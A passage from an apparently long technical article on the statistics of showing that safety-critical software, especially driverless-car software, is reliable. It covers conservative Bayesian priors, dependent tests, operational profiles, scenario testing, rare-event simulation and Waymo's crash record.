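With that floor, their formula gives the last column of the table. Suppose the accident happened just as the company completed its 69 million miles, and the company blamed bad luck, kept its prior and asked to go on testing. It would need almost 1.5 billion further miles to get back to 95%. The prior confidence, which made such a difference before, now changes the total by only a quarter, but the floor has become important. Raising it to 10⁻¹² would cut the total at θ = 0.9 from 1.56 billion to about 0.92 billion miles, although tyre failures have nothing to do with how well the software drives.

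The gap remains large when there are many accidents. For a record with 43 fatalities, Zhao and colleagues calculate that a claim of 0.87 fatalities per 100 million miles would need 79 billion miles of driving to support it at θ = 0.9. With a prior that makes every rate equally likely, the claim would need 6.4 billion miles.

### A worst case for one claim only

The worst prior for one question may be mild for another. Under the worst prior for the claim above, the assessor with θ = 0.1 who has seen 476 million clean miles is 95% sure that the rate is ε and gives the other 5% to a rate just above p. The expected rate is then about 0.065 fatalities per 100 million miles. But the assessor's stated beliefs also fit a prior that puts the doubtful cars at a rate below p, and that prior gives an expected rate of about 0.24. Reusing the first prior because it was "the conservative one" would underestimate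 the expected harm almost fourfold. Zhao and colleagues show that such mistakes make the results too optimistic, so an analyst has to solve for the worst prior again for each new question.

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives a worst-case probability that a system will get through its next m demands without failing. The assessor divides the possible failure probabilities into any number of ranges and states a belief for each. Every prior that fits those beliefs defines one inference problem, and the paper gives an explicit solution for the problem that yields the lowest probability, whether or not failures have been observed. Earlier researchers had solved special cases one at a time.

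Salako and Muhammad revisited Littlewood and Wright's reactor protection example, where a prior that makes every failure probability equally likely required 4,602 failure-free demands for a 99% chance of handling the next 46. They kept only the amounts of belief that this prior gives to failure probabilities below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. An assessor who commits to these three numbers and nothing else needs 46,861 failure-free demands. The worst prior consistent with them puts nearly all the belief on a single failure probability of about 0.00024, and it takes tens of thousands of successes to make that value implausible. With one failure, the requirement is 52,320 demands in total, compared with 9,229 under the original prior. So most of the apparent strength of the original result came from the smooth shape of the prior, which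 Littlewood and Wright chose for reasons unrelated to the reactor.

### Evidence for having no faults

All this depends on a believable value for θ. Much of the evidence about a program concerns how its developers worked, for example whether they reviewed every line and proved some of its properties. Bertolino and Strigini (1998) asked in *Assessing the risk due to software faults* what kind of claim such evidence supports. They noticed that people who build or approve life-critical software think of an extra review as a way to raise the chance that no dangerous fault is left, rather than to lower the failure rate by some amount.

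An assessor who knows that a team usually delivers fault-free programs can say something about the probability of perfection, meaning the probability that a program has no faults. Bertolino and Strigini thought it made sense that the same knowledge does not translate into a failure rate such as 10⁻⁷ per demand. A review may remove the last fault, but it gives little indication of how often a missed fault would cause a failure. That depends on how often users trigger the fault, which can differ enormously between two programs from the same team.

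A claim of perfection is also worth more over a long life. If the program is faulty, let it fail with probability x per demand. Then

P(no failure in T demands) = P(perfect) + (1 − P(perfect)) × (1 − x)ᵀ

The chance that a system has faults but never fails shrinks towards zero as demands accumulate, but the chance that it has no faults stays the same. Bertolino and Strigini imagine a critical system in a million cars that each make 300 trips a year for ten years, or three billion trips. If the system fails on average once in a billion trips, the chance that it never fails is only 5%. If the assessor is instead 90% sure that it has no faults, the chance is at least 90%, whatever the number of trips.

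Testing is still useful when we are 99% confident that a system is perfect, because we don't know how unreliable it would be in the 1% case that it isn't. The first version of the Space Shuttle's software had a bug with more than a 1% chance of causing a synchronisation error at start-up. The Ariane 5 rocket's guidance system had a defect that was certain to destroy the mission. Both projects aimed for very high reliability, and one realistic test could have exposed the Ariane defect.

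Bertolino and Strigini considered 90% confidence in perfection plausible only in favourable cases, such as a program of a few lines that compares one sensor reading with a threshold, or a claim about a single type of failure that a formal proof rules out. They saw no chance of it for a word processor or a large telephone exchange. They added that an assessor would also need statistics on how many similar programs had turned out to be fault-free, and complained that nobody was collecting such data.

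SMIRK's rule for the time to collision might qualify, but its neural network could not, because it missed some pedestrians in tests. Zhao and colleagues accept this and hope to get a high θ from a simple conventional subsystem that supervises the learned one and can, for instance, bring the car to a safe stop. This works if the simple subsystem can detect when to intervene. If it has to recognise a pedestrian first, it needs the learned perception whose failures it was supposed to catch.

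### When the tests are not independent

Every calculation so far has treated the tests as independent, but they may not be. A car that misjudges one patch of heavy rain will probably misjudge the next, and a batch of test cases may all happen to be easy. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows how to include doubt about independence in the analysis, and finds that ignoring that doubt can make the results extremely optimistic.

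They used a model with two unknowns, the failure probability x and the probability λ that a failure follows a failure. If the tests are independent, λ equals x. If λ is larger than x, failures cluster and so do successes. If λ = 1, the system repeats its first result forever, so a system with x = 0.5 would have an even chance of passing a million tests in a row.

In a second paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), Salako and Zhao give an example with 100,000 failure-free tests and an engineering goal of 10⁻⁵. If the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, the 99% upper bound on the failure probability is 0.000047. If the assessor instead assigns a 0.35% probability to positive dependence, the bound becomes 0.1, about 2,000 times higher.

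In this analysis, confidence in the system first rises with the number of successful tests and then falls towards zero. This is because a system exactly at the goal would pass all 100,000 tests only 37% of the time, while a system that fails on one demand in ten but always repeats its first result would pass 90% of the time. For a million tests, the first figure drops below 0.01% and the second is still 90%.

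This seemingly absurd result follows from asking for the worst case. The assessor has said that the tests might be unable to expose failures, and nothing in a clean record contradicts that. The same difficulty was milder in the earlier example, where doubt about the test harness and oracle capped confidence at 98%, because that example assumed that a system meeting its target would never fail during the test. The possibility that the software has no faults also reduces the difficulty here, because a fault-free system would pass any number of tests. If the assessor is 70% confident that the software is fault-free, then with the same 0.35% doubt, confidence in a bound of 10⁻⁴ levels off at about 99.5% instead of collapsing.

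A few failures among many successes can help build confidence, because they rule out a system that always repeats its first result. Further successes can then raise confidence towards certainty. Salako and Zhao show this for driverless cars, which cannot realistically be expected to be perfect. Each additional failure still increases the amount of testing needed, and consecutive failures increase it further. However, if the failures are isolated and the assessor's prior belief in positive dependence is at least as strong as θ, the worst-case confidence stays at zero permanently.

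The model allows each result to depend only on the previous one, and few real systems come close to perfect repetition. The exact figures therefore matter less than how quickly a tiny doubt comes to dominate the result. More clean tests will not remove that doubt, but separate evidence might, such as a check that the test oracle detects faults that engineers insert deliberately.

### Failure logs without failure types

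An assessor can be cautious with every number in a log and still reach an optimistic conclusion because the log omits information. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a safety monitor in a driverless car. The monitor either allows the planned manoeuvre or intervenes. It can raise a false alarm, with probability P, or miss a danger, with probability Q, and the claim is that P + Q is below some limit. A log may record which error occurred or only that there was an error.

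The two kinds of log lead to the same result until the monitor makes its first error. Suppose that error is a false alarm. With a coarse log, the assessor uses the worst prior given "one failure" and finds that a finite amount of further success can restore the lost confidence.

With a detailed log, worst-case confidence may never recover. Suppose the assessor can justify a lower bound for P + Q, but not for P and Q separately. The evidence then allows that a good monitor's only errors are misses. In that case, a good monitor could not have produced the observed false alarm, so worst-case confidence falls to zero and stays there. This does not happen with the coarse log, which records only "a failure", because a good monitor could always have produced a failure of some kind.

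The assessor can avoid the collapse by showing that neither kind of error is ever less likely than, say, 10⁻¹⁵. Even then, the two logs differ greatly. In an example where the monitor has made 900 billion correct decisions before its first error, an assessor using the detailed log needs about ten trillion more to restore the confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as with the coarse log.

The guarantee from conservative Bayesian inference holds only for the data and model that the assessor put in. Salako and Muhammad also give a way to handle coarse logs. For any given prior, the confidence from a coarse log is a weighted average of the confidences from all the detailed logs consistent with it. An assessor with two unlabelled failures should therefore calculate the worst-case confidence for two false alarms, for two misses and for one of each, and use the lowest.

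Salako and Muhammad's logs are synthetic, and the drop to zero depends on accepting that a monitor could be incapable of one type of error. The distinction between the two types still matters, because SMIRK's anomaly detector reduced one and increased the other, which a single count of failures would have hidden. Labelling the errors is also difficult. When a monitor makes a car brake and there is no collision, someone has to simulate what would have happened without braking, and Salako and Muhammad do not model mistakes in those labels.

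### Where the prior confidence comes from

The obvious objection to this approach is that θ is itself a judgement. In the driverless-car example, raising θ from 0.1 to 0.9 cuts the required driving by 400 million miles, and raising it to 0.95 eliminates the driving requirement. The approach therefore seems to let an engineer assume a rate of 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ when they cannot test for it.

Salako and Muhammad, who developed the method, accept part of this. In their 2025 paper, they write that questions remain about the best way to obtain even partial priors from experts, and that claims of ultra-high reliability will need priors that strongly influence the result. In their 2026 paper, they point to formal procedures for eliciting expert judgement, which American nuclear risk assessors have used where data were lacking. These procedures are meant to make a judgement open to inspection and less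 prone to bias. They do not uncover a true value of θ, because there isn't one. Where experts can defend different values, Salako and Muhammad recommend repeating the calculation across the range. If the experts in the driving example argue for values between 0.5 and 0.9, 273 million clean miles would satisfy all of them, so they would not need to agree on a single value.

Asking an assessor only for θ is a good answer to the charge that the method is arbitrary, because a full prior curve requires many more judgements, most of them invisible. It is a weaker answer to the complaint that the evidence is missing. Zhao and colleagues suggest starting from the fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that later proved free of safety faults. That is reasonable for shutdown devices with decades of history, but a new driverless car has few comparable predecessors.

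The formula is perhaps most informative when an assessor uses it to work out how much prior confidence a claim requires. Suppose a company has driven 20 million miles without a fatality and wants to claim, with 95% confidence, that its cars are as safe as human drivers. Solving for θ shows that the assessor must have been 94% confident, before the driving began, that the cars were a hundred times safer than human drivers.

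## Whether the tests represent the conditions of use

If the company with 20 million fatality-free miles drove them only on dry roads, its record is no evidence about snow, and nothing in the calculation would show the omission. A bound on a failure rate holds only for the distribution from which the tests were drawn. According to Salako and Zhao, the probability of generating a test case must equal the probability of meeting it in operation. For driving software, a test case is a sequence of sensor values over time. *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory* (2024) applies the same condition to random testing, whose results support a claim about reliability in use only if the operational profile is accurate.

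### The floor set by untested exposure

Suppose that a detector's tests cover the situations that make up 99.9% of its encounters with pedestrians. Nobody knows how it behaves in the other 0.1%, which all take place in freezing fog. Its overall failure probability is

p = 0.999 × p(tested) + 0.001 × p(untested)

Since p(untested) could be as high as 1, no upper bound on p can fall below 0.001. After 3,000 clean tests, the bound on the tested part is 0.001 and the overall bound is about 0.002. After 30 million clean tests, the bound on the tested part is close to zero, but the overall bound has only fallen to about 0.001.

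The floor exists because the testers' method left out fog, not because fog is rare. If the testers had picked 30 million encounters at random from real use, about 30,000 of them would have been in fog, and the ordinary zero-failure bound would apply.

Even a few tests in the right conditions lower the floor a great deal, and by more than the 30 million tests elsewhere. Sixty encounters in freezing fog without a failure bound the failure probability there at about 0.05, so the fog can then contribute at most 0.00005 to the total.

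The figure of 99.9% also needs evidence. If engineers record 3,000 random encounters in real use and all of them belong to situations that the tests covered, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that untested situations make up at most 0.1% of encounters. The recording takes little effort because engineers don't have to work out whether the detector failed, although they must notice when an encounter doesn't belong to any tested situation.

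### How learned components break the assumption

Developers rarely collect data in the proportions of real use. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) explains that they tend to balance the categories so that the model performs well in all of them, especially when they do not yet know how people will use it. Suppose that half of a test set shows dry days, on which the detector misses 1% of pedestrians, and half shows wet nights, on which it misses 10%. The measured miss rate is 5.5%, but if 95% of encounters in use happen on dry days and the rest on wet nights, the rate in use would be 1.45%. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes a procedure for this correction. Engineers model how often each class of conditions occurs and reweight existing test results to match,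 which is possible only for classes that have been tested.

Wrong labels cause a different error. A test compares the detector's answers with labels made by people. If the labellers overlooked one pedestrian in 500 and the detector overlooks the same people, the test counts those misses as correct, and the measured miss rate is about 0.002 too low, however many images the test contains. This could easily happen if the same team labelled the training images, because the detector would have learned from their mistakes.

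A representative test set can also become outdated. In *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components*, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2023) use "dataset shift" to mean encountering data that the training data did not represent. They study an unmanned aircraft that taxis autonomously. A neural network uses images from a wing camera to estimate how far the nose wheel is from the centreline, and the aircraft has to stay on the runway at night, in rain and in crosswinds. If a shift only changes the mix of familiar conditions, for example through more night operations in winter, reweighting those conditions can correct for it. Unfamiliar conditions add to the untested exposure.

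Developers weaken a test set further each time they reuse it, just as unlimited attempts at the reactor test would eventually let a poor system pass. If they learn only whether each version of a detector passed, they can correct for this by dividing the permitted error among the attempts. With ten versions and a permitted error of 5%, a claim of "fewer than one miss in 100" requires about 530 clean encounters instead of 300. Once they look at the missed images and retrain the network on similar ones, no simple correction works, because the test set has in effect become training data.

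Finally, a neural network can classify an image correctly but misclassify a copy with changes too small for a person to notice. Researchers call such a copy an adversarial example. A correct result on one test image is therefore weak evidence that the network will classify even nearly identical images correctly.

### Dividing the input space into cells

Dong and colleagues built a reliability model that takes both the small changes and the operational profile into account. They divide the input space into m small cells. For each cell i, they estimate the probability λᵢ that the model misclassifies a random input from that cell, and the probability Opᵢ that the next input in use falls there. The overall probability of misclassification is the weighted sum

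λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ

All the inputs in a cell need to have the same correct answer. For this, Dong and colleagues rely on an earlier observation that examples with different labels in image data sets are always at least some minimum distance apart. If the cells are smaller than that distance, one labelled example gives the correct answer for its whole cell. Testers can then generate any number of new inputs there without having anyone label them.

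In the simplest demonstration, the model sorts points in a square into two groups. Dong and colleagues split the square into 62,500 cells, estimated each cell's weight from the density of the collected points, and tested random points in every cell. The weighted failure probability was 0.0049, while the unweighted average over the cells was 0.0030. Weighting raised the figure because most errors lay near the boundary between the groups, where points were also most common.

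Both figures are far below the 0.018 error rate on the ordinary test set. Dong and colleagues take this as a sign that the model is robust, but it may partly reflect how they treat cells that contain no labelled point. In those cells, they take the model's most common answer as the correct label. If the model gets most of such a cell wrong, the method counts those wrong answers as right. Dong and colleagues accept that this is a strong assumption wherever a model performs worse than random guessing. Their upper bound at 97.5% confidence, also about 0.0049, is doubtful too. It follows from their formula only if the figure they list as a variance is really a standard error. If it is a variance, the bound should be about 0.0088.

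The method is hard to apply when inputs have many dimensions, because the number of cells grows exponentially. In Dong and colleagues' study of an underwater robot, each image consists of 196,608 numbers, and splitting the range of each number in two would give 2¹⁹⁶⁶⁰⁸ cells. They therefore train a second network to compress each image to eight numbers, estimate the density of the compressed images, and test small neighbourhoods around a random selection of them. At this stage they also treat the errors in the individual weights and local failure rates as negligible.

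This makes the calculation feasible, but every neighbourhood surrounds an image that is already in the data set. The sum for the square included the empty cells, whereas the sum for real images leaves them out, as if they had no weight. The result therefore omits the untested exposure, even though that exposure is no smaller in practice.

### Scenario-based testing

Makers of driverless cars face the same choice between sampling what is common and looking for what is difficult. Waiting for difficult situations on the road takes too many miles, so companies stage them in simulators and on test tracks. A logical scenario specifies a type of event and a range for each parameter, such as a car cutting in at a gap of 5 to 50 metres, while a concrete scenario fixes all the values.

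*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) defines the probability of failure per scenario as the chance that the car fails in one concrete scenario drawn at random from real operation. This probability is a weighted sum like the one Dong and colleagues use, with logical scenarios in place of cells. Ordinary driving draws scenarios at random with the correct weights. In scenario-based testing, engineers choose how many tests to run for each logical scenario, so the results must be weighted before they can support a failure rate.

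Scenario-based testing is said to find faults more efficiently. Zhao and colleagues test this with a model in which a car has a single fault that causes a failure in a fraction q of all scenarios. If the fault shows up during testing, the developers remove it completely. The table shows their two cases with q = 0.0001, 100 logical scenarios, 10,000 tests and a fault that affects only one logical scenario.

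| Share of real driving in the affected scenario | Chance that 10,000 random scenarios miss the fault | Chance that 100 tests of each logical scenario miss it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 37% | 0.003% |
| 20% | 37% | 95% |

In the first row, the affected scenario is rare but the car fails in a tenth of its concrete versions, so 100 deliberate tests almost certainly expose the fault. In the second, the scenario is common but the car fails in only one of 2,000 versions. Random driving encounters it 2,000 times, while the scenario-based testers spend 99% of their tests on other scenarios. Random driving becomes the better method once the affected scenario makes up more than 1% of real driving, which is its share of the scenario-based test. The engineers would therefore have to know where the fault is to tell which method suits their car.

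It is also hard to know when to stop testing. Many teams stop when their tests cover a list of scenarios, but Zhao and colleagues point out that complete coverage leaves the residual risk unknown. The test set in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) has 743 cases for 13 driving skills, drawn from low-, medium- and high-risk regions. Only 33 cases involve pedestrians or other vulnerable road users crossing away from a crosswalk. Even if these were a random sample of such crossings, passing all 33 would show only that the failure probability there is below 8.7%, at 95% confidence.

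Statistical stopping rules ask for more. With the formula in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, showing that a failure probability is below 0.001 takes about 7,700 random cases if its true value is half that. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) sets a minimum for each cell of the scenario space. To keep the measured success rate within ε of the true rate with probability 1 − δ, a cell needs

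n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

independent tests. If ε and δ are both 0.05, this is 738 tests. The guarantee applies to one cell at a time, and extending it to 100 cells at once raises the figure to 1,659 per cell. An error of 0.05 is also far too coarse for a safety claim about rare failures, and reducing ε to 0.001 takes 1.8 million tests in a single cell.

### Simulating rare failures

Only simulators can run tests in such numbers. Search programs are good at finding simulated crashes, but *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) points out that neither a counterexample nor a failed search for one shows whether the failure rate is below a limit. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) instead frames the task as estimating a probability. Engineers choose a continuous measure of safety, such as the smallest distance to another car, and estimate how often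 it falls below a threshold in normal traffic.

In plain simulation, engineers draw scenarios from the operational profile and count the failures. To estimate a small probability p with a relative standard error e, they need about 1/(p × e²) runs. *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019) gives ten million runs for an event with probability 0.001 and an error of 1%. By the same formula, a one-in-a-million event takes 100 million runs for a relative standard error of 10%, and almost four times as many for 95% confidence that the estimate is within 10% of the true value.

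Importance sampling reduces the number of tests needed by simulating dangerous scenarios more often than they occur in real use and correcting for the difference. If a scenario x has probability p(x) in real use and q(x) in the simulation, each failure in that scenario counts as p(x)/q(x) of a failure. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models* (2017) shows that the estimated failure rate is correct on average if the simulation can produce every scenario that real use can.

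Suppose that a car crashes in 1% of cases when another car cuts in at a very short gap, and that such cut-ins occur once in 10,000 encounters. The crash probability is then one in a million per encounter. If the engineers simulate only short-gap cut-ins, each crash has a weight of 1/10,000. In 10,000 runs they would expect about 100 crashes, which gives an estimate of 100 × (1/10,000) / 10,000, or one in a million, with an error of about 10%. Simulating ordinary encounters would take about 100 million runs to reach the same precision.

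Now suppose that the car also crashes whenever it meets an overturned lorry, and that one encounter in 100,000 involves one. The true crash probability is then 11 in a million. The simulation never produces an overturned lorry, so the estimate stays at one in a million. The reported error also stays at 10%, because the engineers calculate it from the simulated runs.

A cautious engineer might draw 10% of the runs from the ordinary profile to catch such surprises. This satisfies the mathematical condition, but 10,000 runs would still have only about a 1% chance of including an overturned lorry. If they did include one, the single crash would raise the estimate to about one in a thousand. The estimate is therefore correct on average, but 99 times in 100 the engineer reports a figure eleven times too low, and once in 100 a figure about 90 times too high.

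Programs that search for failures may also find only one type. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) combines several sampling distributions to capture more than one. Another method, called splitting, approaches the failure in stages. *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) estimates the probability of passing each of a series of increasingly strict danger thresholds and multiplies the results, so six steps with a probability of one in ten each give one in a million. It reports better results than plain simulation and importance sampling on several driving requirements. However, splitting depends on near misses leading towards the failure, and a detector that does not recognise a lorry may give no such warning.

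Practitioners interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026) already use similar techniques, but find that the large number of scenario parameters limits these techniques. The weights can also be wrong. If short-gap cut-ins actually occur once in 1,000 encounters, the engineers' estimate of the cut-ins' contribution is ten times too low.

### From the simulator to the road

All these estimates are for the simulated car. Zhao and colleagues propose checking the simulator by comparing the car's estimated failure rate in simulation with an estimate from a small road test. They require the two estimates to differ by less than a tolerance ε, with a chosen level of confidence.

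In the paper's example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 comparable simulated scenarios (2.25%). The calculated chance that the two rates are within two percentage points of each other is 83%, below the required 95%. Doubling the number of simulated runs raises this only to 91%. The engineers then improve the simulator and get 58 near misses in 2,000 runs, which just meets the requirement. A further 50,000 runs give a rate of 2.83%, with a 95% interval from 2.69% to 2.98%.

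That narrow interval is for the rate in the simulator. The check allowed a difference of two percentage points between the simulator and the road, so the rate on the road could be anywhere from about 1% to 5% and still be consistent with the check. More simulation reduces the sampling error, but only changing the simulator can reduce its bias.

The method works here because near misses are common. Crashes are rare enough that 500 scenarios would probably produce none either on the road or in simulation, so the two results would agree however poor the simulator was. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that engineers also need evidence about the simulator's physical models and how carefully its developers built them. Similar rates can also hide different failures. Comparing totals gives equal weight to a simulated crash that could never happen on the road, which does little harm,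 and a real hazard missing from the simulator, which may be catastrophic.

### Estimating performance by situation

Road data avoid the problem of simulation and show which situations lack evidence. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose collecting this data in shadow mode, where a learned component runs in the vehicle without controlling it. They divide the operating conditions into situations such as "rain at night", count successes and failures in each, and weight the results by how often each situation occurs. If the car detects fog with only 80% confidence, a failure adds 0.8 to the failure count for fog and the remaining 0.2 to the other possible situations.

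For each situation, they report an expected success rate and an uncommitted share, which measures the uncertainty that remains because evidence is limited. With n observations, this share is 2/(n + 2), so it starts at one and shrinks as data accumulate.

Herd and colleagues tried the method on a neural network that finds objects in BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 images from driving. They used the 10,000 validation images, which have labels for weather and time of day. These are their results for finding people:

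| Conditions | People found | People missed | Expected success rate | Uncommitted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The pooled figure does not show how the system performs in fog. The sample of 22 people in fog is small, but if their results are independent, a standard 95% interval for the success rate runs from 8% to 45%, clearly below the rate on clear days. However, people in the same image share the same fog, so the evidence is weaker than 22 independent results would be.

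When Herd and colleagues combine the situations into one figure, the expected success rate is again 0.653, because the weights come from the same images. The uncommitted share is 21 times larger than in the pooled result but still below 0.2%, so an engineer who looks only at the total would hardly notice the difference. The results for individual situations are more useful because they show where the car should not drive yet, or where engineers should collect more data.

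In a separate simulated study with known failure rates, the method recovered the correct rate for each of eight situations over 5,000 trials. Describing situations in more detail would leave hardly any data for most of them, since ten features with three values each give 59,049 situations. The method also counts every miss within a situation equally, although missing a nearby person matters more than missing a distant one. It gives old results full weight even after the component's performance has changed. Herd and colleagues add that the overall figure does not account for situations that nobody has encountered or thought of.

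### Unknown hazardous situations

Under ISO 21448, developers classify scenarios as known or unknown, and as hazardous or not. They must reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and argue that the residual risk from unknown ones is acceptably low. Since nobody can plan a test for an unknown scenario, developers search for them, for example with long drives on public roads and randomised simulation, and keep monitoring the vehicles after release. Once they find a scenario, they can test it. The standard does not fix a universal failure rate, so developers set and justify the acceptance criteria themselves.

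ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends this approach to artificial intelligence in road vehicles. Developers have to show that their data sets suit the intended conditions of use, argue that the remaining errors are acceptable, and monitor the component in service for conditions that the data did not cover. In their safety case templates, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) likewise treat insufficient test coverage as a source of doubt that the argument should address explicitly.

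The Good–Turing estimate gives a rough probability that the next encounter will be of a type not yet seen. Suppose engineers sort 10,000 random encounters into types and find ten types that occurred exactly once. The estimate is then about 10/10,000, or 0.001. If nothing is known about how the car handles new types, this is the same floor as in the fog example. The estimate depends on how finely the engineers divide encounters into types, and it leaves out encounters that the car's sensors fail to register.

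## The road record of driverless cars as safety evidence

Driving on public roads avoids a simulator's bias, but showing that a car is safe this way takes a great many miles. In 2016, when Google's 55 self-driving test cars had covered 1.3 million miles, *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, calculated how many would be enough. It concluded that no company could prove its cars safe by test-driving them before releasing them to the public. Google's project is now Waymo, a taxi company whose cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Those miles are enough to show that the cars are involved in fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities, but too few to show the same for deaths.

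### The forecast of 2016

Kalra and Paddock started from the 2013 US rates of 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. They asked how many miles a driverless car would need to drive to do each of three things at 95% confidence.

| Task | Deaths | Injuries | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
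| Estimate the car's rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show that a car 20% better than human drivers is better | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The first row is the zero-failure bound. For the second, the precision depends on the number of failures x, because a 95% interval extends about 1.96/√x of the estimate to either side. A precision of 20% therefore takes (1.96/0.2)², or 96, failures, and 96 deaths at the human rate take 8.8 billion miles. The third row comes from

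n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ))²

where H is the human rate and λ the car's. The 1.645 keeps the chance of praising a car that is no better than a human driver at 5%, and the 0.842 gives a car that really is 20% better an 80% chance of passing. Without the 0.842, that chance is only 50% and the distance for deaths drops to 5 billion miles. Small improvements are very expensive to demonstrate, since the difference H − λ is squared. For a 5% reduction in deaths, Kalra and Paddock give 215 billion miles.

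They imagined 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, which would take 12.5 years to cover the first figure in the table and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion miles. Waymo now runs almost 4,000 cars, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), and it added about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026 alone. But nearly all of Waymo's miles came after the public release, so the forecast that nobody could collect the evidence beforehand was correct. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) puts Waymo's driverless distance in Phoenix at 74,000 miles in 2020, the year its public service began there.

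### The record to June 2026

Waymo compares the number of crashes its cars have had, whoever was at fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Its data hub gives each difference as a number and a percentage, from which we can calculate the counts. It lists 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death, a reduction of 94.82%, so human drivers would have had about 58 and Waymo had three. The rates for individual cities give the same total, with one crash in Phoenix and two in San Francisco.

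| Crash outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

These intervals follow from the crash counts if crashes are independent and the human rate is known exactly. They account only for random variation in the crash counts, so they would be just as narrow if the human benchmark were wrong.

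Waymo's reported reduction in the most serious crashes has grown with each update, but the record can't show whether its cars are improving or have stayed the same. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo published a peer-reviewed comparison over 56.7 million miles in 2025, and eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* gives its figure as 85%. In March 2026, Waymo (2026) reported 92% over 170 million miles, and in June Waymo (2026) reported 94% over more than 220 million. The latest figure is 95%. The last three figures are all consistent with the same three crashes divided by a growing distance. If such crashes had continued at three per 170 million miles, there would still have been a 17% chance of none in the next 100 million.

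The count of three crashes is provisional because Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports, and a crash counts as "unknown" until its report arrives. Adding three more to the count would lower the reduction from 95% to 90%.

### Injuries are settled, deaths are not

A simple test shows how differently the same miles bear on injuries and deaths. Let the car drive until human drivers would have had 6.3 events, and declare it better if it has had two or fewer. A car that only equals human drivers passes 5% of the time, while one with 82% fewer events passes 89% of the time. (Kalra and Paddock's formula does not suit such a large improvement, because it relies on an approximation for 30 or more failures.)

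Human drivers would have 6.3 injury crashes in 1.7 million miles of the kind of driving Waymo does, and Waymo has driven about 160 times that far. At the 2013 death rate, human drivers would take 578 million miles to reach 6.3 deaths, and Waymo has driven less than half that distance. If it keeps adding 50 million miles a quarter, it will reach 578 million around the end of 2027.

Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes, and says that it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. Since its three most serious crashes include any deaths, the number of fatal crashes in the comparison must be between zero and three, unless some of the "unknown" cases were fatal. None of these counts would support the claim that the fatality rate is below the human 1.09 per 100 million miles:

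| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | Upper bound per 100 million miles, at 95% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 2.32 |
| 3 | 2.86 |

A record with no fatal crash would need only about four million more miles to meet the target. With one death, an assessor using Zhao and colleagues' worst-case prior would need 1.56 billion miles in total, even after starting with 90% confidence that the cars met the engineering goal. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash in the federal reports on highly automated vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024, but Waymo's driverless cars covered only about 50 million miles in that period, so the upper bound on their fatal crash rate is about 6 per 100 million miles.

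The figure of 1.09 is also hard to compare with Waymo's record. It includes freeways, which Waymo's comparison leaves out. It also counts a death in a two-car crash once against the miles of both cars, whereas any fatal crash involving a Waymo counts fully against Waymo's miles. The right human rate for these streets could be higher or lower, which would change the mileage required.

There are still good reasons to expect fewer deaths with Waymo's cars than with human drivers. Human drivers would have had about three deaths alongside those 58 serious crashes. If a similar share of Waymo's serious crashes is fatal, its death rate is far below theirs. Waymo adds that its cars do not speed and have no driver who could be drunk or looking at a phone. In its simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it,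 and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

The first argument assumes that injuries and deaths are correlated for driving software as they are for human drivers, and the second relies on a simulator. A rare perception failure at high speed could kill someone without first causing lesser injuries. An Uber development vehicle killed a pedestrian in 2018, and Waymo has not driven enough miles to rule out similar failures at the human fatality rate.

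### Disputes about the benchmark

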